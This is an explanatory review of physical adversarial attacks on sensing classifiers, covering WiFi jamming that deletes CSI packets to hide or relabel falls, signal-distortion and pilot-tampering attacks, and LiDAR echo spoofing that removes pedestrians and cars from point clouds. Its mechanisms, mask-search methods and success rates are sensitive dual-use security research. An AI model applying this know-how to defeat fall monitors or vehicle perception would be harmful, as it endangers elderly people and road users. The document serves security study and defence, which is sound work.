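# Adversarial attacks on sensing classifiers by removing or jamming physical signals

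## What a sensing classifier sees when part of its signal is missing

A sensing classifier is a learned model that assigns a label, such as "fall" or "pedestrian", to a physical measurement. The measurement may come from a WiFi receiver in a flat, a radar, or a car's roof-mounted LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Mistakes by some of these classifiers can hurt people. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) list uses of radio sensing, including fall detection in elderly care, the detection of children left alone in cars, and intrusion detection. They note that companies already sell home security products based on WiFi sensing.

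The software in a sensing classifier treats its measurements as accurate. An attacker can remove part of a measurement without touching the software, by interfering with the radio waves or light that the sensor depends on. The classifier then produces a label from the remaining data. The harm depends on where in the process the data was lost and how the software handles the gap, so it helps to follow a single measurement from start to finish.

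### From event to label

Kortz and colleagues describe sensing as a chain. A physical event, such as a person falling, changes the signal reaching the sensor. The sensor turns the signal into a recorded measurement, software extracts features (the speed of a movement, for instance), and the classifier infers an event from those features. They described the chain for wireless sensing but say it applies equally to cameras, LiDAR and radar. Information lost at one link is unavailable to every later link, although later software often estimates the missing part.

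In WiFi sensing the signal is ordinary network traffic. A radio wave travels from transmitter to receiver along several paths at once, one of them direct and the others by way of walls, furniture and people. The receiver estimates the combined effect for every packet, because it needs the estimate to decode the data. This estimate is the channel state information, or CSI. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, give the standard formula for its value at frequency f:

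H(f) = Σᵢ αᵢ · e^(−j2πfτᵢ)

Path i weakens the signal by a factor αᵢ and delays it by τᵢ, and the receiver gets the sum over all paths. When a person moves, the paths that bounce off the body change length, which changes their delays and therefore the sum.

Each packet gives one such estimate per frequency, and a movement lasts for many packets. *Time to Think the Security of WiFi-based Behavior Recognition Systems* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the recording as a matrix with one row per packet and one column per frequency. At 100 packets per second, a two-second movement fills 200 rows. Software filters the matrix and reduces it to a list of features. The classifier then computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one.

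If a packet never arrives, the data has no row for it. This often happens without an attacker. *Multi-Station WiFi CSI Sensing Framework Robust to Station-wise Feature Missingness* (2026) mentions packet loss and access points whose operating systems cannot guarantee that packets are sent on schedule. The receiver can usually work out how many packets it missed, since a sensing system sends them at regular intervals. *LoFi* (2024) counts the losses between two packets by multiplying the time gap by the packet rate, subtracting one and rounding. At 100 packets per second, a gap of 0.04 seconds means three lost packets.

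Most systems then fill the gap. *WECAR* (2025) uses linear interpolation, which draws a straight line for each frequency between the last valid value before the gap and the first one after it. This is harmless when the gap is short and the person is sitting still, but if the person hit the floor during the gap, the classifier receives a straight line in place of the impact. *CSI-BERT2* (2024) reports that interpolation fails at high loss rates and leads to wrong inferences. Developers may also exclude damaged recordings from the training data. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, a 2025 evaluation of foundation models for WiFi sensing, removed every clip with more than 10% of its packets missing. A model trained on such data gets few examples of the inputs an attack would produce.

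LiDAR loses data differently. The sensor fires a laser pulse in a known direction, times the echo, and calculates the distance as half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022, *You Can't See Me*). A detector then searches the full set of points, called the point cloud, for shapes such as cars and pedestrians.

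For each direction, a LiDAR sensor captures a full waveform, the intensity of the returning light over time. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that a processor turns a peak in this waveform into a point and discards the rest to save storage, bandwidth and time. Driving software may then drop any point implausibly close to the sensor. Both steps make sense in ordinary traffic, but they mean that a genuine echo can reach the sensor and never reach the classifier. A lost WiFi packet leaves a gap in the expected sequence of packets, but a missing LiDAR point may look just like open space, because a pulse fired into an empty sky also returns no echo.

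### Removal, jamming and injection

A removal attack makes genuine measurements disappear, or causes the system to discard them, before they reach the classifier. Jamming emits a signal that stops the sensor from sending or receiving its own. Injection, also called spoofing, adds false measurements that the sensor accepts as real. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR, treats injection and removal as the two main kinds, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) divides LiDAR spoofing into the same two.

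The words overlap in practice, because "removal" names a result while "jamming" and "injection" name ways of interfering. Three cases show how.

WiFi devices share a channel by listening before they send and waiting if they detect another signal. A jammer that keeps the channel busy therefore removes sensing packets by stopping the transmitter from sending them. Liu and colleagues call the resulting missing rows "CSI absence".

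Cao and colleagues removed genuine LiDAR points by injecting false echoes that appeared to come from very near the sensor. The sensor recorded these strong echoes instead of the genuine ones, and the software then deleted the false echoes as too close to be real, leaving no points for a pedestrian.

LiDAR jamming of the kind that Yoshida and colleagues study fills the point cloud with noise. The genuine echoes still arrive, but they are usually weaker than the attacker's pulses, so the peak detector misses them. The classifier receives a random scene instead of the real one, which shows that a removal attack does not always leave a blank patch.

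Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. In evasion, the attacker wants the monitor to miss an event, such as a fall, so that no alarm sounds. In steering, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "sitting down" for a fall. Researchers more often distinguish between untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do, and targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the label. An untargeted attack on a fall detector amounts to evasion, since any label other than "fall" suppresses the alarm. Steering is harder because only one wrong label counts as success.

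### What an attacker can do from outside

Much of the research on adversarial attacks assumes that the attacker can edit the input file. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) call these on-signal attacks and distinguish them from physical attacks, which work only through the environment. They note that an on-signal attacker must already have complete access to the system and the captured signal. Such an attacker could presumably overwrite the label directly. Editing files is still a useful laboratory method for finding weaknesses, and Han and colleagues find that most earlier attacks on radio-based activity recognition took this form.

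An attacker who edits a recorded file has much more control than one who jams the signal. Suppose a WiFi recording has 200 rows, one per packet, and 50 frequencies. The file editor can set each of the 10,000 values, look at the result, and try again before handing over the file. A jammer can only remove whole rows, because stopping a packet from going out removes all 50 of its values. Interference also lasts for some time, so neighbouring rows tend to be lost too. The jammer must act during the movement, without seeing the recording. No two falls produce the same matrix, so a pattern of gaps designed on one recording has to work on a future one.

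Other sensors also limit what an attacker can do. Kortz and colleagues model an attacker who places a programmable reflecting panel in the victim's room but cannot read or alter the sensor's channel estimates. The panel can add signal paths but cannot remove the direct path or the reflections off the walls. With LiDAR, the attacker's beam spreads wider than the sensor. Yoshida and colleagues explain that receivers measuring at the same moment therefore all pick up the same pulses, so the attacker cannot single one out.

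For this reason, a success rate from edited files is weak evidence of what would happen in a room or on a road. Physical attackers do have one advantage. *ATLAS* notes that roadside attacks on LiDAR need no access to the model's parameters and that standard cybersecurity defences have difficulty detecting them, because the attacker does not break into a system.

### Missing data as a mask

The usual mathematical definition of an adversarial attack does not fit missing data well. Han and colleagues state it in the common form. Given a classifier F and an input x, the attacker looks for a change d such that

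F(x + d) ≠ F(x), with ‖d‖ < ε.

The bars stand for a measure of size, such as the largest change to any one value, and ε is the budget, a small number that keeps the altered input close to the original. Modas and colleagues allow more general changes than addition, but they still limit distortion so that the attack does not considerably change or destroy the information in the signal.

Removal destroys information by design. A better description uses a loss mask m, a string with one digit per row, 1 if the row arrived and 0 if it did not. For a measurement H,

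Hᵢ′ = mᵢ · Hᵢ

where Hᵢ is row i. The attacker chooses only the zeros. A surviving row keeps exactly the values it would have had anyway. One caution about the notation is that a multiplication by zero produces a row of zeros, whereas a real receiver simply has no row. What the classifier finally gets depends on a further rule, which may close up the gap, leave zeros in it or interpolate across it.

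We can write the mask in the additive form by setting d = −Hᵢ for each missing row and d = 0 elsewhere, but no budget ε then allows exactly what a jammer can do. Deleting a reading changes it by its full size, so a small ε rules out removing any strong reading. An ε large enough to allow the deletion would also let the attacker raise or lower any reading by the same amount, and so add events that never happened.

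To make additive changes more physically realistic, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) allows only those that preserve the natural correlations across time, frequency and antennas. This suits attacks that distort a signal, but it does not describe missing rows. Removal is more naturally limited by the number of missing rows and the number of gaps they form. Liu and colleagues limited their jamming in this way, keeping the number and length of the gaps close to those they had found in normal recordings.

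### A small example with ten readings

For example, a fall detector might record ten readings of motion strength, ignore any that are missing, and report a fall if the average of the rest is above 3. During a real fall, the readings are 1, 2, 1, 2, 8, 9, 7, 2, 1, 1. Mask A deletes readings 2 to 4, and mask B deletes readings 5 to 7.

| | Mask | Readings left | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
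| No loss | 1111111111 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 8, 9, 7, 2, 1, 1 | 3.4 | Fall |
| Mask A | 1000111111 | 1, 8, 9, 7, 2, 1, 1 | 4.1 | Fall |
| Mask B | 1111000111 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.4 | No fall |

A defender can learn fairly little from the loss rate alone, because the effect depends on which readings are missing. Masks A and B both remove 30% of the detector's data, but mask A makes the fall slightly more obvious, while mask B erases it. Of the 120 ways to delete three readings out of ten, 25 change the label. If the three readings must be consecutive, as in a single burst of interference, three of the eight possible deletions change the label.

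An additive attacker who may shift each reading by at most 0.3 can lower the average only to 3.1, so the alarm still sounds. Mask B changes one reading by 9, thirty times that limit, and leaves the other seven unchanged.

The rule for filling gaps also determines which gaps are dangerous, though the person who wrote the preprocessing code may not have considered this. If the detector replaces missing readings with zeros and divides by ten, mask A gives an average of 2.9, and a gap that was harmless in the table now hides the fall. With linear interpolation, mask A gives 4.25 and mask B gives 1.6, so the labels are the same as in the table.

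Steering the classifier toward a particular wrong label requires a third label. Suppose an average above 1.5 and up to 3 means "sitting down" and a lower average means "no event", with missing readings again ignored. Deleting readings 5 to 7 produces "no event", while deleting 4 to 6 or 6 to 8 leaves one strong reading and produces "sitting down". An attacker who can shift the burst by one position can therefore choose between the two wrong labels.

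Removing readings can hide a fall from this detector but cannot make it report a false one, because in a quiet room where every reading is 1, no mask can raise the average above 3. A learned classifier has no such guarantee. *CSI-BERT2* notes that packet loss may carry information, since a body that blocks the direct path weakens the signal and causes more packets to fail. A model could learn to treat gaps as a sign of movement, and jamming would then add false evidence of movement as well as remove real evidence.

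### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can try every mask when there are only ten readings, but 200 rows have about 10⁶⁰ possible masks, so an attacker who wants a particular label needs a search method. The standard method for additive attacks is to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the classifier's output changes as each input value changes slightly, and then take small steps in the most damaging direction.

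Gradients cannot directly guide a jamming attack, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. A WiFi transmitter compares the signal it detects with a threshold, then sends or waits. Making the interfering signal slightly stronger almost always removes the same packets, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. At the threshold, a packet disappears all at once, so the gradient does not exist. The attacker also cannot partly delete a row of data to test whether deleting all of it would help. Some attackers get around the lack of useful gradients by building a smooth model of the physics and computing gradients through that.

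The alternative is derivative-free search, which *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) also lists as black-box, gradient-free and zeroth-order optimisation. These methods try a candidate, observe its score, and use the scores so far to choose the next one. Liu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. The algorithm scores a collection of strings by how strongly the classifier favours the wanted label, copies the better ones, splices parts of them together, flips a few digits at random, and repeats. The procedure needs only candidates and their scores, so nothing in it is specific to WiFi. Its drawback is the number of trials it needs, which *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) uses as the main measure of a method's efficiency. The same work advises against these methods wherever derivatives can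 be obtained with reasonable effort. Trials take little effort with a stored recording and a copy of the classifier, but in a stranger's home each trial would require someone to fall again.

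## The case that missing data can steer a classifier: jamming WiFi sensing

Liu, He and colleagues (2022) reported in *Physical-World Attack towards WiFi-based Behavior Recognition* that they could make a WiFi classifier misclassify one activity as another they had chosen in advance, just by blocking some of its packets. They presented the work at INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, and *Time to Think the Security of WiFi-based Behavior Recognition Systems* is the longer journal version.

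In both versions, Liu and colleagues claim to be the first, to their knowledge, to carry out both untargeted and targeted attacks on WiFi behaviour recognition in the physical world. Other researchers caused wrong labels over the air at about the same time. *IS-WARS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did so by distorting CSI, and *WiAdv* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) misled a gesture recogniser with crafted radio signals more than 70% of the time on average. The new part of Liu and colleagues' claim appears to be that missing data alone can steer the label.

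### How a busy channel deletes measurements

The attack exploits carrier sensing, the rule that makes a WiFi transmitter wait while its channel is busy so that devices sharing the channel don't garble each other's packets. An attacker can trigger it with WiFi signals that comply with the standard. The transmitter keeps checking the channel and waits until the power falls below its threshold. A packet sent after the jamming stops measures the room at that later moment, so it cannot replace the missing measurements.

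Liu and colleagues found that the attack worked about as well with glass, wood or a concrete wall in the way. A wall weakens the attacker's signal, but this does not matter as long as the signal still exceeds the transmitter's threshold. Varying the sensing rate from 100 to 1,000 packets per second also had no clear effect on the attack's success rate. An 80-millisecond gap removes eight rows at the lower rate and eighty at the higher one, but it hides the same part of the movement.

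### Random gaps within ordinary limits

Huang and colleagues had rejected jamming because they expected the transmitter and receiver to detect the disruption easily. Liu and colleagues addressed this by keeping the gaps that jamming leaves in the data similar to those that occur anyway. They rebuilt six WiFi sensing systems from published descriptions, used them to collect more than 2,000 normal recordings in a laboratory, and found gaps in over half of the recordings. These gaps occur when people's bodies block the signal, other WiFi devices occupy the channel, or imperfect hardware drops packets.

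Most of these gaps lasted less than 80 milliseconds, and recordings usually had fewer than eight per second. (The conference version gives eight as the maximum, while the wording of the journal version suggests only that most recordings stayed below it.) Liu and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to eight gaps per second, each shorter than 80 milliseconds. They argue that a jammed recording within these limits is hard to tell from a normal one.

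The untargeted attack jams at random times within this allowance. It divides each second into eight 125-millisecond segments and, in each one, jams for a random duration of up to 80 milliseconds, starting at a random moment. The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, and the gaps have no repeating pattern for a defender to find.

Under these limits, a recording could lose nearly 64% of its rows and still count as ordinary, because eight gaps of just under 80 milliseconds add up to almost 640 milliseconds. If the random durations are evenly spread between zero and 80 milliseconds, the untargeted attack removes about 31% of the recording on average. The limits also apply to the number of gaps and their length separately, so a recording with eight long gaps passes even if the normal recordings with eight gaps had only short ones. A gap that starts late in one segment can also run into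 the next and exceed 80 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues report that most jammed recordings fell within the limits, which implies that some did not. These factors may help explain why an anomaly detector they built caught nearly every attack.

To see why random gaps mislead a classifier, they plotted the features of normal and jammed recordings of walking, sitting and falling in two dimensions. The normal recordings formed a separate cluster for each activity, while the jammed ones were almost completely mixed. Jammed walking lay closer to normal sitting than to normal walking. Distances on the plot are only a rough guide because it compresses many features into two dimensions, but the pattern fits the drop in accuracy they later measured.

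### Scoring a mask

With random gaps, the attacker can't choose which wrong label the classifier outputs. For a targeted attack, Liu and colleagues use the genetic algorithm to search for a loss mask that produces the label the attacker wants. A two-second recording has 2²⁰⁰ possible masks (about 10⁶⁰). The limits on gaps rule out most of them but leave more than 10²⁷, far too many to try one at a time.

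To score a mask, they take a stored recording of the real behaviour, such as a fall, and delete the rows that the mask marks with 0. They then run a classifier on the remaining rows. The mask's score, or fitness, is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the attacker wants, such as "sitting down". This works even with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no useful gradient even without jamming.

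The attacker cannot see the probabilities that the victim's system computes, so they train a surrogate classifier. Liu and colleagues propose setting up a similar room with similar device positions, recording people there, and training the surrogate on the recordings. This assumes that similar rooms produce similar recordings. Their direct evidence is two recordings of a kick, one from a laboratory and one from a hall, that have roughly the same shape.

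In the threat model, the attacker knows the type of classifier the victim uses, but not the values it learned in training. The attacker can also detect when a person starts to move.

A mask that works on a stored recording may fail in the room because it starts late. The attacker first has to notice the movement, and the jamming signal takes time to go out. In the ten-reading example, shifting the mask by one position changed the wrong label, so Liu and colleagues score each mask at several delays. To delay a mask by two packets, they add two 1s at the front and drop the last two digits, which turns 1110001111 into 1111100011.

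Because no two recordings of a behaviour are alike, the final version of the score also adds up the results over many of them. For a mask m and a wanted label b, it is

F(m) = Σⱼ Σᵢ ωᵢ · p_b(Hⱼ ∘ Dᵢ(m))

where Hⱼ is recording j of the real behaviour, Dᵢ(m) is the mask delayed by i packets, and the symbol ∘ means that the mask deletes rows from the recording. The term p_b is the surrogate's probability for label b. The weight ωᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with the delay, so a mask cannot lose more for failing at a long delay than at a short one. Liu and colleagues consider delays of zero to five packets, which is up to 50 milliseconds at 100 packets per second. A mask gets a high score only if it works on many recordings and still works when it is slightly late.

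### One generation by hand

The search starts with random masks that satisfy the limits on gaps. Liu and colleagues call the algorithm's copying step duplication, its splicing step crossover and its flipping step mutation.

In a small example with invented scores, the attacker wants the classifier to label a fall as "sitting down", the recording has ten rows, and the collection has four masks. Duplication replaces the worst mask with a copy of the best. Crossover then swaps the last five digits of that copy with those of the third mask, and mutation flips the sixth digit of the fourth mask.

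| Mask before | Score | Operation | Mask after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110011111 | 0.40 | Kept as it is | 1110011111 | 0.40 |
| 0111101111 | 0.10 | Replaced by a copy of the first mask, then crossover with the third | 1110010011 | 0.70 |
| 1111110011 | 0.30 | Crossover with the copy | 1111111111 | 0.05 |
| 1011111101 | 0.20 | Sixth digit flipped | 1011101101 | 0.25 |

The first mask had a gap at rows 4 and 5, and the third had one at rows 7 and 8. Crossover happened to put both gaps into one mask, which scores 0.70, and left the other mask with none. The mask without gaps leaves the fall untouched, so it scores close to zero, and the next round of duplication will probably discard it. Mutation made only a small difference here, but it can create gaps or restore packets where none of the current masks has them.

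The total score rose from 1.00 to 1.40, so the algorithm accepts the new generation. If the total falls or a new mask breaks the limits on gaps, Liu and colleagues repeat the crossover and mutation with new random choices. The search stops after ten consecutive failures to improve the total, and the attacker uses the highest-scoring mask.

In one run that Liu and colleagues plot, the algorithm went through seven generations of 50 masks, so it tried at most 350 of the 10⁶⁰ possible patterns. Such a short search might not find the best mask. It can settle on one that beats all similar masks even though a very different one would do better. Liu and colleagues suggest some standard remedies, such as adding new random masks to the collection. But an attacker only needs a mask that produces the wanted label often enough.

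### The experiments

Liu and colleagues rebuilt four published systems. WiFall recognises four activities, including falls, with a random forest. STFT recognises six activities with logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features. SignFi recognises ten hand signs with a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. WiLSTM recognises six activities with a network that processes a recording in time order. Each rebuilt system classified at least 97% of normal recordings correctly. The rebuilt STFT reached 99.7%, although its original developers had reported 90.5% at best.

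They tested the systems in a laboratory, a home and a hall. Volunteers aged 21 to 29 performed the activities on request, and each recording lasted two seconds. The journal version reports 14,772 normal recordings, 16,479 under untargeted attack and 31,270 under targeted attack. It lists 17 volunteers in the introduction but 25 in the description of the experiment. The conference version lists 17 throughout and has exactly 3,840 fewer recordings of each kind, so the 17 in the journal version is probably left over from the earlier text.

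The untargeted success rate is the accuracy on normal recordings minus the accuracy on jammed ones. The subtraction excludes mistakes the system would have made anyway. WiFall, for example, was right 98.5% of the time normally and 26.2% of the time under attack in its worst room, which gives a rate of 72.3%. The targeted success rate is the share of jammed recordings that received the label the attacker wanted, counted over all combinations of real behaviour and target label.

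The table gives the highest rates in the journal version for an attacker with an ordinary network card. The accuracy under attack follows from the definition. The last column gives an upper bound on how well random gaps could do as a targeted attack.

| System | Labels | Normal accuracy | Highest untargeted rate | Accuracy under that attack | Highest targeted rate | Ceiling for random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
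| WiFall | 4 | 98.5% | 72.3% | 26.2% | 55.2% | 33.3% |
| STFT | 6 | 99.7% | 84.0% | 15.7% | 54.5% | 20.0% |
| SignFi | 10 | 97.6% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 47.5% | 11.1% |
| WiLSTM | 6 | 97.3% | 52.6% | 44.7% | 51.0% | 20.0% |

The ceiling matters because a targeted attack has to do better than chance. Random gaps produce many wrong labels, and some of these will be the label the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues used random gaps as their baseline and report that the genetic algorithm did better on all four systems, but they show the baseline only in a bar chart, without values.

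A baseline can be estimated because each jammed recording receives only one label. If the gaps are unrelated to the attacker's choice of target, their average success over all possible targets cannot exceed one divided by the number of wrong labels, which is one in three for WiFall and one in nine for SignFi. The untargeted results suggest that the real baseline was lower, at roughly 25%, 17%, 10% and 11% for the four systems in the order of the table. The genetic algorithm's rates are well above these figures. This comparison assumes that the highest targeted rates are averages over all the combinations, as the definition implies, and that each combination had about the same number of recordings. If both assumptions hold, the pattern of the gaps influenced which wrong label the classifier gave, and this is the best evidence in the work that missing data can steer a classifier.

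The abstracts of both versions give success rates of 80% for untargeted attacks and 60% for targeted ones, which are more favorable than the results in the table. With the network card, untargeted attacks passed 80% on two of the four systems, and no targeted attack reached 60%. With a second kind of transmitter, the highest targeted rates were 61.2%, 52.0%, 50.5% and 54.2%, so the abstracts' 60% reflects the best case on one system. A fairer summary is that the attacker got the chosen label about half the time. That result looks stable, since the network card's highest rates differ by at most 2.2 percentage points between the two versions.

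The untargeted rates varied more. WiFall did worse under attack in the laboratory than in the other rooms, and Liu and colleagues think hardware imperfections and the many WiFi access points there probably caused this. Some of the attack's measured success in that room may therefore be due to ordinary interference. In another series of tests, the rate for WiLSTM ranged from 52.3% to 71.5%, which they attribute to the random choice of gaps. This 19-point spread again suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on which rows go missing.

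Liu and colleagues use a fall that the classifier labels "sitting down" as their main illustration, but they report only averages over all combinations of behaviours, not the result for falls, which matters most for a safety monitor. A fall may be easier or harder to disguise than the average movement. Each mask is also specific to one real behaviour. An attacker who detects that a person has started to move does not yet know whether the movement is a fall, and by the time they know, it is too late to start the mask. In practice the attacker would have to use the fall mask on every movement. That might be acceptable to someone who only wants to suppress fall alarms, as long as the mask does not make some other movement look like a fall, but the experiments do not measure how a mask affects behaviours it was not designed for.

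### Distorting the signal instead of deleting it

Most other attacks on WiFi sensing leave the packets in place and change their contents. IS-WARS uses interference from another wireless standard that shares part of WiFi's frequency band. If the transmitter sends a known signal x over a channel h, and the interference behaves like an extra channel g, the receiver gets

y = (h + g) · x + noise.

The receiver divides by x to estimate the channel and gets roughly h + g instead of h. If the interference is weak enough, the WiFi transmitter does not wait and the receiver still decodes the packet correctly, so ordinary network traffic continues. Huang and colleagues also found that a standard denoising method moved the distorted signals further from the clean ones.

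They, too, search for good interference without gradients, but their method would not work for jamming. It changes one setting of the attack slightly in each direction, measures the effect on the CSI, and estimates a slope from the difference. The slope is useful because distortion changes gradually, whereas jamming removes a packet all at once.

To test the attack, Huang and colleagues recorded 25,000 seconds of data from ten volunteers performing five activities. They trained a neural network on clean recordings and compared the attacker with a harmless device that used the same wireless standard at a fixed place near the WiFi equipment.

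| Condition | Packets delivered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added interference | 87.6% | 93% |
| Harmless device | 49.1% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.1% | 53% |
| Both | 47.4% | 59% |

Huang and colleagues call 53% close to random guessing, which is hard to accept because guessing among five labels would be right about 20% of the time. The second and third rows show that the system lost far more packets to the harmless device than to the attacker, yet the classifier was much more accurate with the harmless device. Huang and colleagues explain that the packets that got past the harmless device were mostly those with little distortion. Accuracy was slightly higher with both devices than with the attacker alone.

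This seems at odds with Liu and colleagues' results. Losing half of the packets lowered accuracy by 17 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment, while in Liu and colleagues', random gaps that probably removed about a third of the recording lowered it by 53 to 87 points in the worst rooms. The systems differ in too many ways to be sure why, but two differences seem relevant. Huang and colleagues' network lost about 12% of its packets even without added interference, so the classifier had probably seen plenty of gaps in training. Their volunteers also performed each activity for 100 seconds at a time. If a gap hides one wave of the hand, the recording still contains many others, whereas a two-second recording of a fall contains only one impact. Missing data may therefore be a more serious problem for monitors of brief, rare events than for those that follow continuous activity.

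Distortion can also create false evidence. Of the four gentle activities Huang and colleagues tested, rest was the easiest to attack, with 61.25% of the recordings misclassified. They explain that the interference made a still person's CSI look more like hand movements. Removal could not create false evidence in the simple detector with ten readings.

Later researchers have mostly continued to use distortion. In *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed an attack that adds a perturbation of limited size, which they searched for using a swarm of candidates that move towards the best solutions found so far. They report that accuracy fell by 79.6% in activity recognition and 65.2% in breathing monitoring. They also object that the jamming attack and IS-WARS had each been tested on only one application, although the journal version of the jamming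 paper adds a short test on user authentication. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to gesture recognition in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, found a way to control the CSI more precisely. Every WiFi packet begins with a fixed sequence called the pilot symbols. The receiver knows what the transmitter should have sent, compares it with what arrived, and attributes the difference to the room. If the transmitter secretly scales the pilot symbol at frequency k by a factor αₖ, the receiver concludes that the room did the scaling. For row i and frequency k, the estimate becomes

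H′ᵢₖ = αₖ · Hᵢₖ

A loss mask multiplies whole rows by 0 or 1, while altered pilots change the balance between frequencies and don't necessarily delete any row. Because αₖ can vary smoothly, Li and colleagues could use ordinary gradient methods to find good values. They also chose values that work across different activities, since an attacker cannot know in advance what the person will do. Masks designed for a single behaviour don't address this problem.

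Li and colleagues tested their attack with 35 participants over three months and report success rates of 90.47% against activity recognition and 83.83% against user authentication. They describe it as the first physical attack on WiFi sensing systems that use deep learning, although two of the four systems in the jamming experiments were neural networks. They object to earlier attacks that disrupt the channel because users will notice the lost packets and poorer connection, which is much the same objection that Huang and colleagues make to jamming. Their attack avoids most of this disruption but requires control of the software in the victim's WiFi transmitter, while a jammer only has to share the channel.

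## The case that the weakness is general: hiding objects from LiDAR and radar

WiFi jamming exploits a rule that makes transmitters wait while their channel is busy. LiDAR has no such rule and fires its laser whether or not other light is present, but it is also vulnerable to removal attacks. Since 2021, researchers have described three ways to make cars and pedestrians disappear from a LiDAR's point cloud, and two of them have worked on real sensors.

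WiFi receivers, LiDARs and radars all take their measurements through a medium that anyone can use. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a LiDAR accepts a foreign laser pulse as an echo because the pulse arrives through the same physical channel as a genuine one. When two echoes come from the same direction, the spinning LiDARs common on self-driving cars record only the strongest by default. All three attacks exploit this by sending a stronger pulse than the object reflects.

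The attacks differ in where the false echo puts the point in the LiDAR point cloud. Without an attack, a laser pulse that hits a pedestrian 12 metres from the sensor adds a point at 12 metres.

| Attack | Apparent distance of the false echo | What the detector receives |
|---|---|---|
| Object Removal Attack | Somewhat farther away, say 15 metres | A point behind the pedestrian |
| Physical Removal Attack | Very close to the sensor, say 0.3 metres | Nothing, because software deletes the point |
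| High-frequency removal | Random | A stray point, or nothing if the distance is outside the sensor's range |

### Moving points behind the object

Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, proposed moving points out of an object's bounding box, the three-dimensional box a detector draws around each object it finds. The attacker sends an echo that arrives slightly later than the genuine one, so the point appears farther away along the laser beam. If enough points leave the box, the detector no longer recognises the object.

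Hau and colleagues assume an attacker who has a device within the LiDAR's line of sight and knows where the object's points are, but knows nothing about the detector. They let the attacker move up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, a limit taken from earlier experiments on LiDAR spoofing. Their program picked points on the object at random and moved each one back by a random distance, rather than searching for the most damaging points.

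The test used 3,769 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded driving data, and two learned detectors, PointRCNN and Point-GNN. The table shows average precision for objects that are moderately hard to detect. Average precision is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

| Object | Detector | No attack | 10 points moved | 200 points moved |
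|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PointRCNN | 78.6 | 65.1 | 31.1 |
| Car | Point-GNN | 88.8 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Pedestrian | PointRCNN | 54.9 | 43.0 | 19.0 |
| Pedestrian | Point-GNN | 70.3 | 70.3 | 26.6 |
| Cyclist | PointRCNN | 56.3 | 39.0 | 9.4 |
| Cyclist | Point-GNN | 64.4 | 64.2 | 3.7 |

Moving ten points noticeably lowered PointRCNN's scores but made almost no difference to Point-GNN's scores for pedestrians and cyclists. Moving 200 points made both detectors do badly on everything. The detector's design therefore seems to matter when an attacker can move only a few points, but much less when the attacker can move most of them.

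These scores fall when a detector misplaces an object as well as when it misses one, so they don't measure how many objects vanished. A detection of a car counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, measured as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. A detector that found the car but placed its box a metre too far back would score lower, although a vehicle using it might well brake. Hau and colleagues also measured recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and report that it fell below 25% for pedestrians and cyclists on both detectors. Objects near the sensor were harder to hide because they reflect more pulses, so 200 points are a smaller share of their total.

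All of this was done in software, by editing recorded point clouds to simulate what a LiDAR spoofer could plausibly do. The attack needs precise timing because the attacker has to respond to particular laser pulses and not others. Of the three, it provides the weakest evidence about real sensors, although later hardware experiments produced a cruder version of the same displacement.

### Replacing echoes so that software deletes them

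Cao and colleagues tested their attack on a real sensor. The attack makes genuine points disappear by creating false echoes that seem too close, which software then deletes. The deletion can happen in the sensor's own firmware, the driver software that passes its data on, or the driving software that uses the data. Each has its own minimum distance, and the attacker can use whichever is largest. Setting the minimum to zero in the driving software does not solve the problem, because the firmware's limit usually stays in place and users cannot normally change it. In the tests, the genuine points also disappeared when the sensor recorded two echoes per pulse.

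The assumed attacker stands at the roadside and has studied the LiDAR model, either from its manual or by buying one. They don't need access to the detector or a carefully designed pattern of points. The WiFi attack required much more, because the attacker had to train a surrogate classifier and search for a mask.

Cao and colleagues ran their hardware tests on one LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16. Indoors, they could reliably remove every point in a 45-degree sector, or about 3,600 points. Outdoors, a pedestrian walked in front of a stationary car carrying the LiDAR. While the pedestrian was in the attacked sector, all of their points disappeared from the LiDAR data, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, no longer detected them.

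They then drove the car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. The abstract reports a 92.7% success rate for this test, apparently counted scan by scan. Success meant that the cone lost at least 90% of its points, not that a detector missed it. The cone lost all of its points 83.6% of the time.

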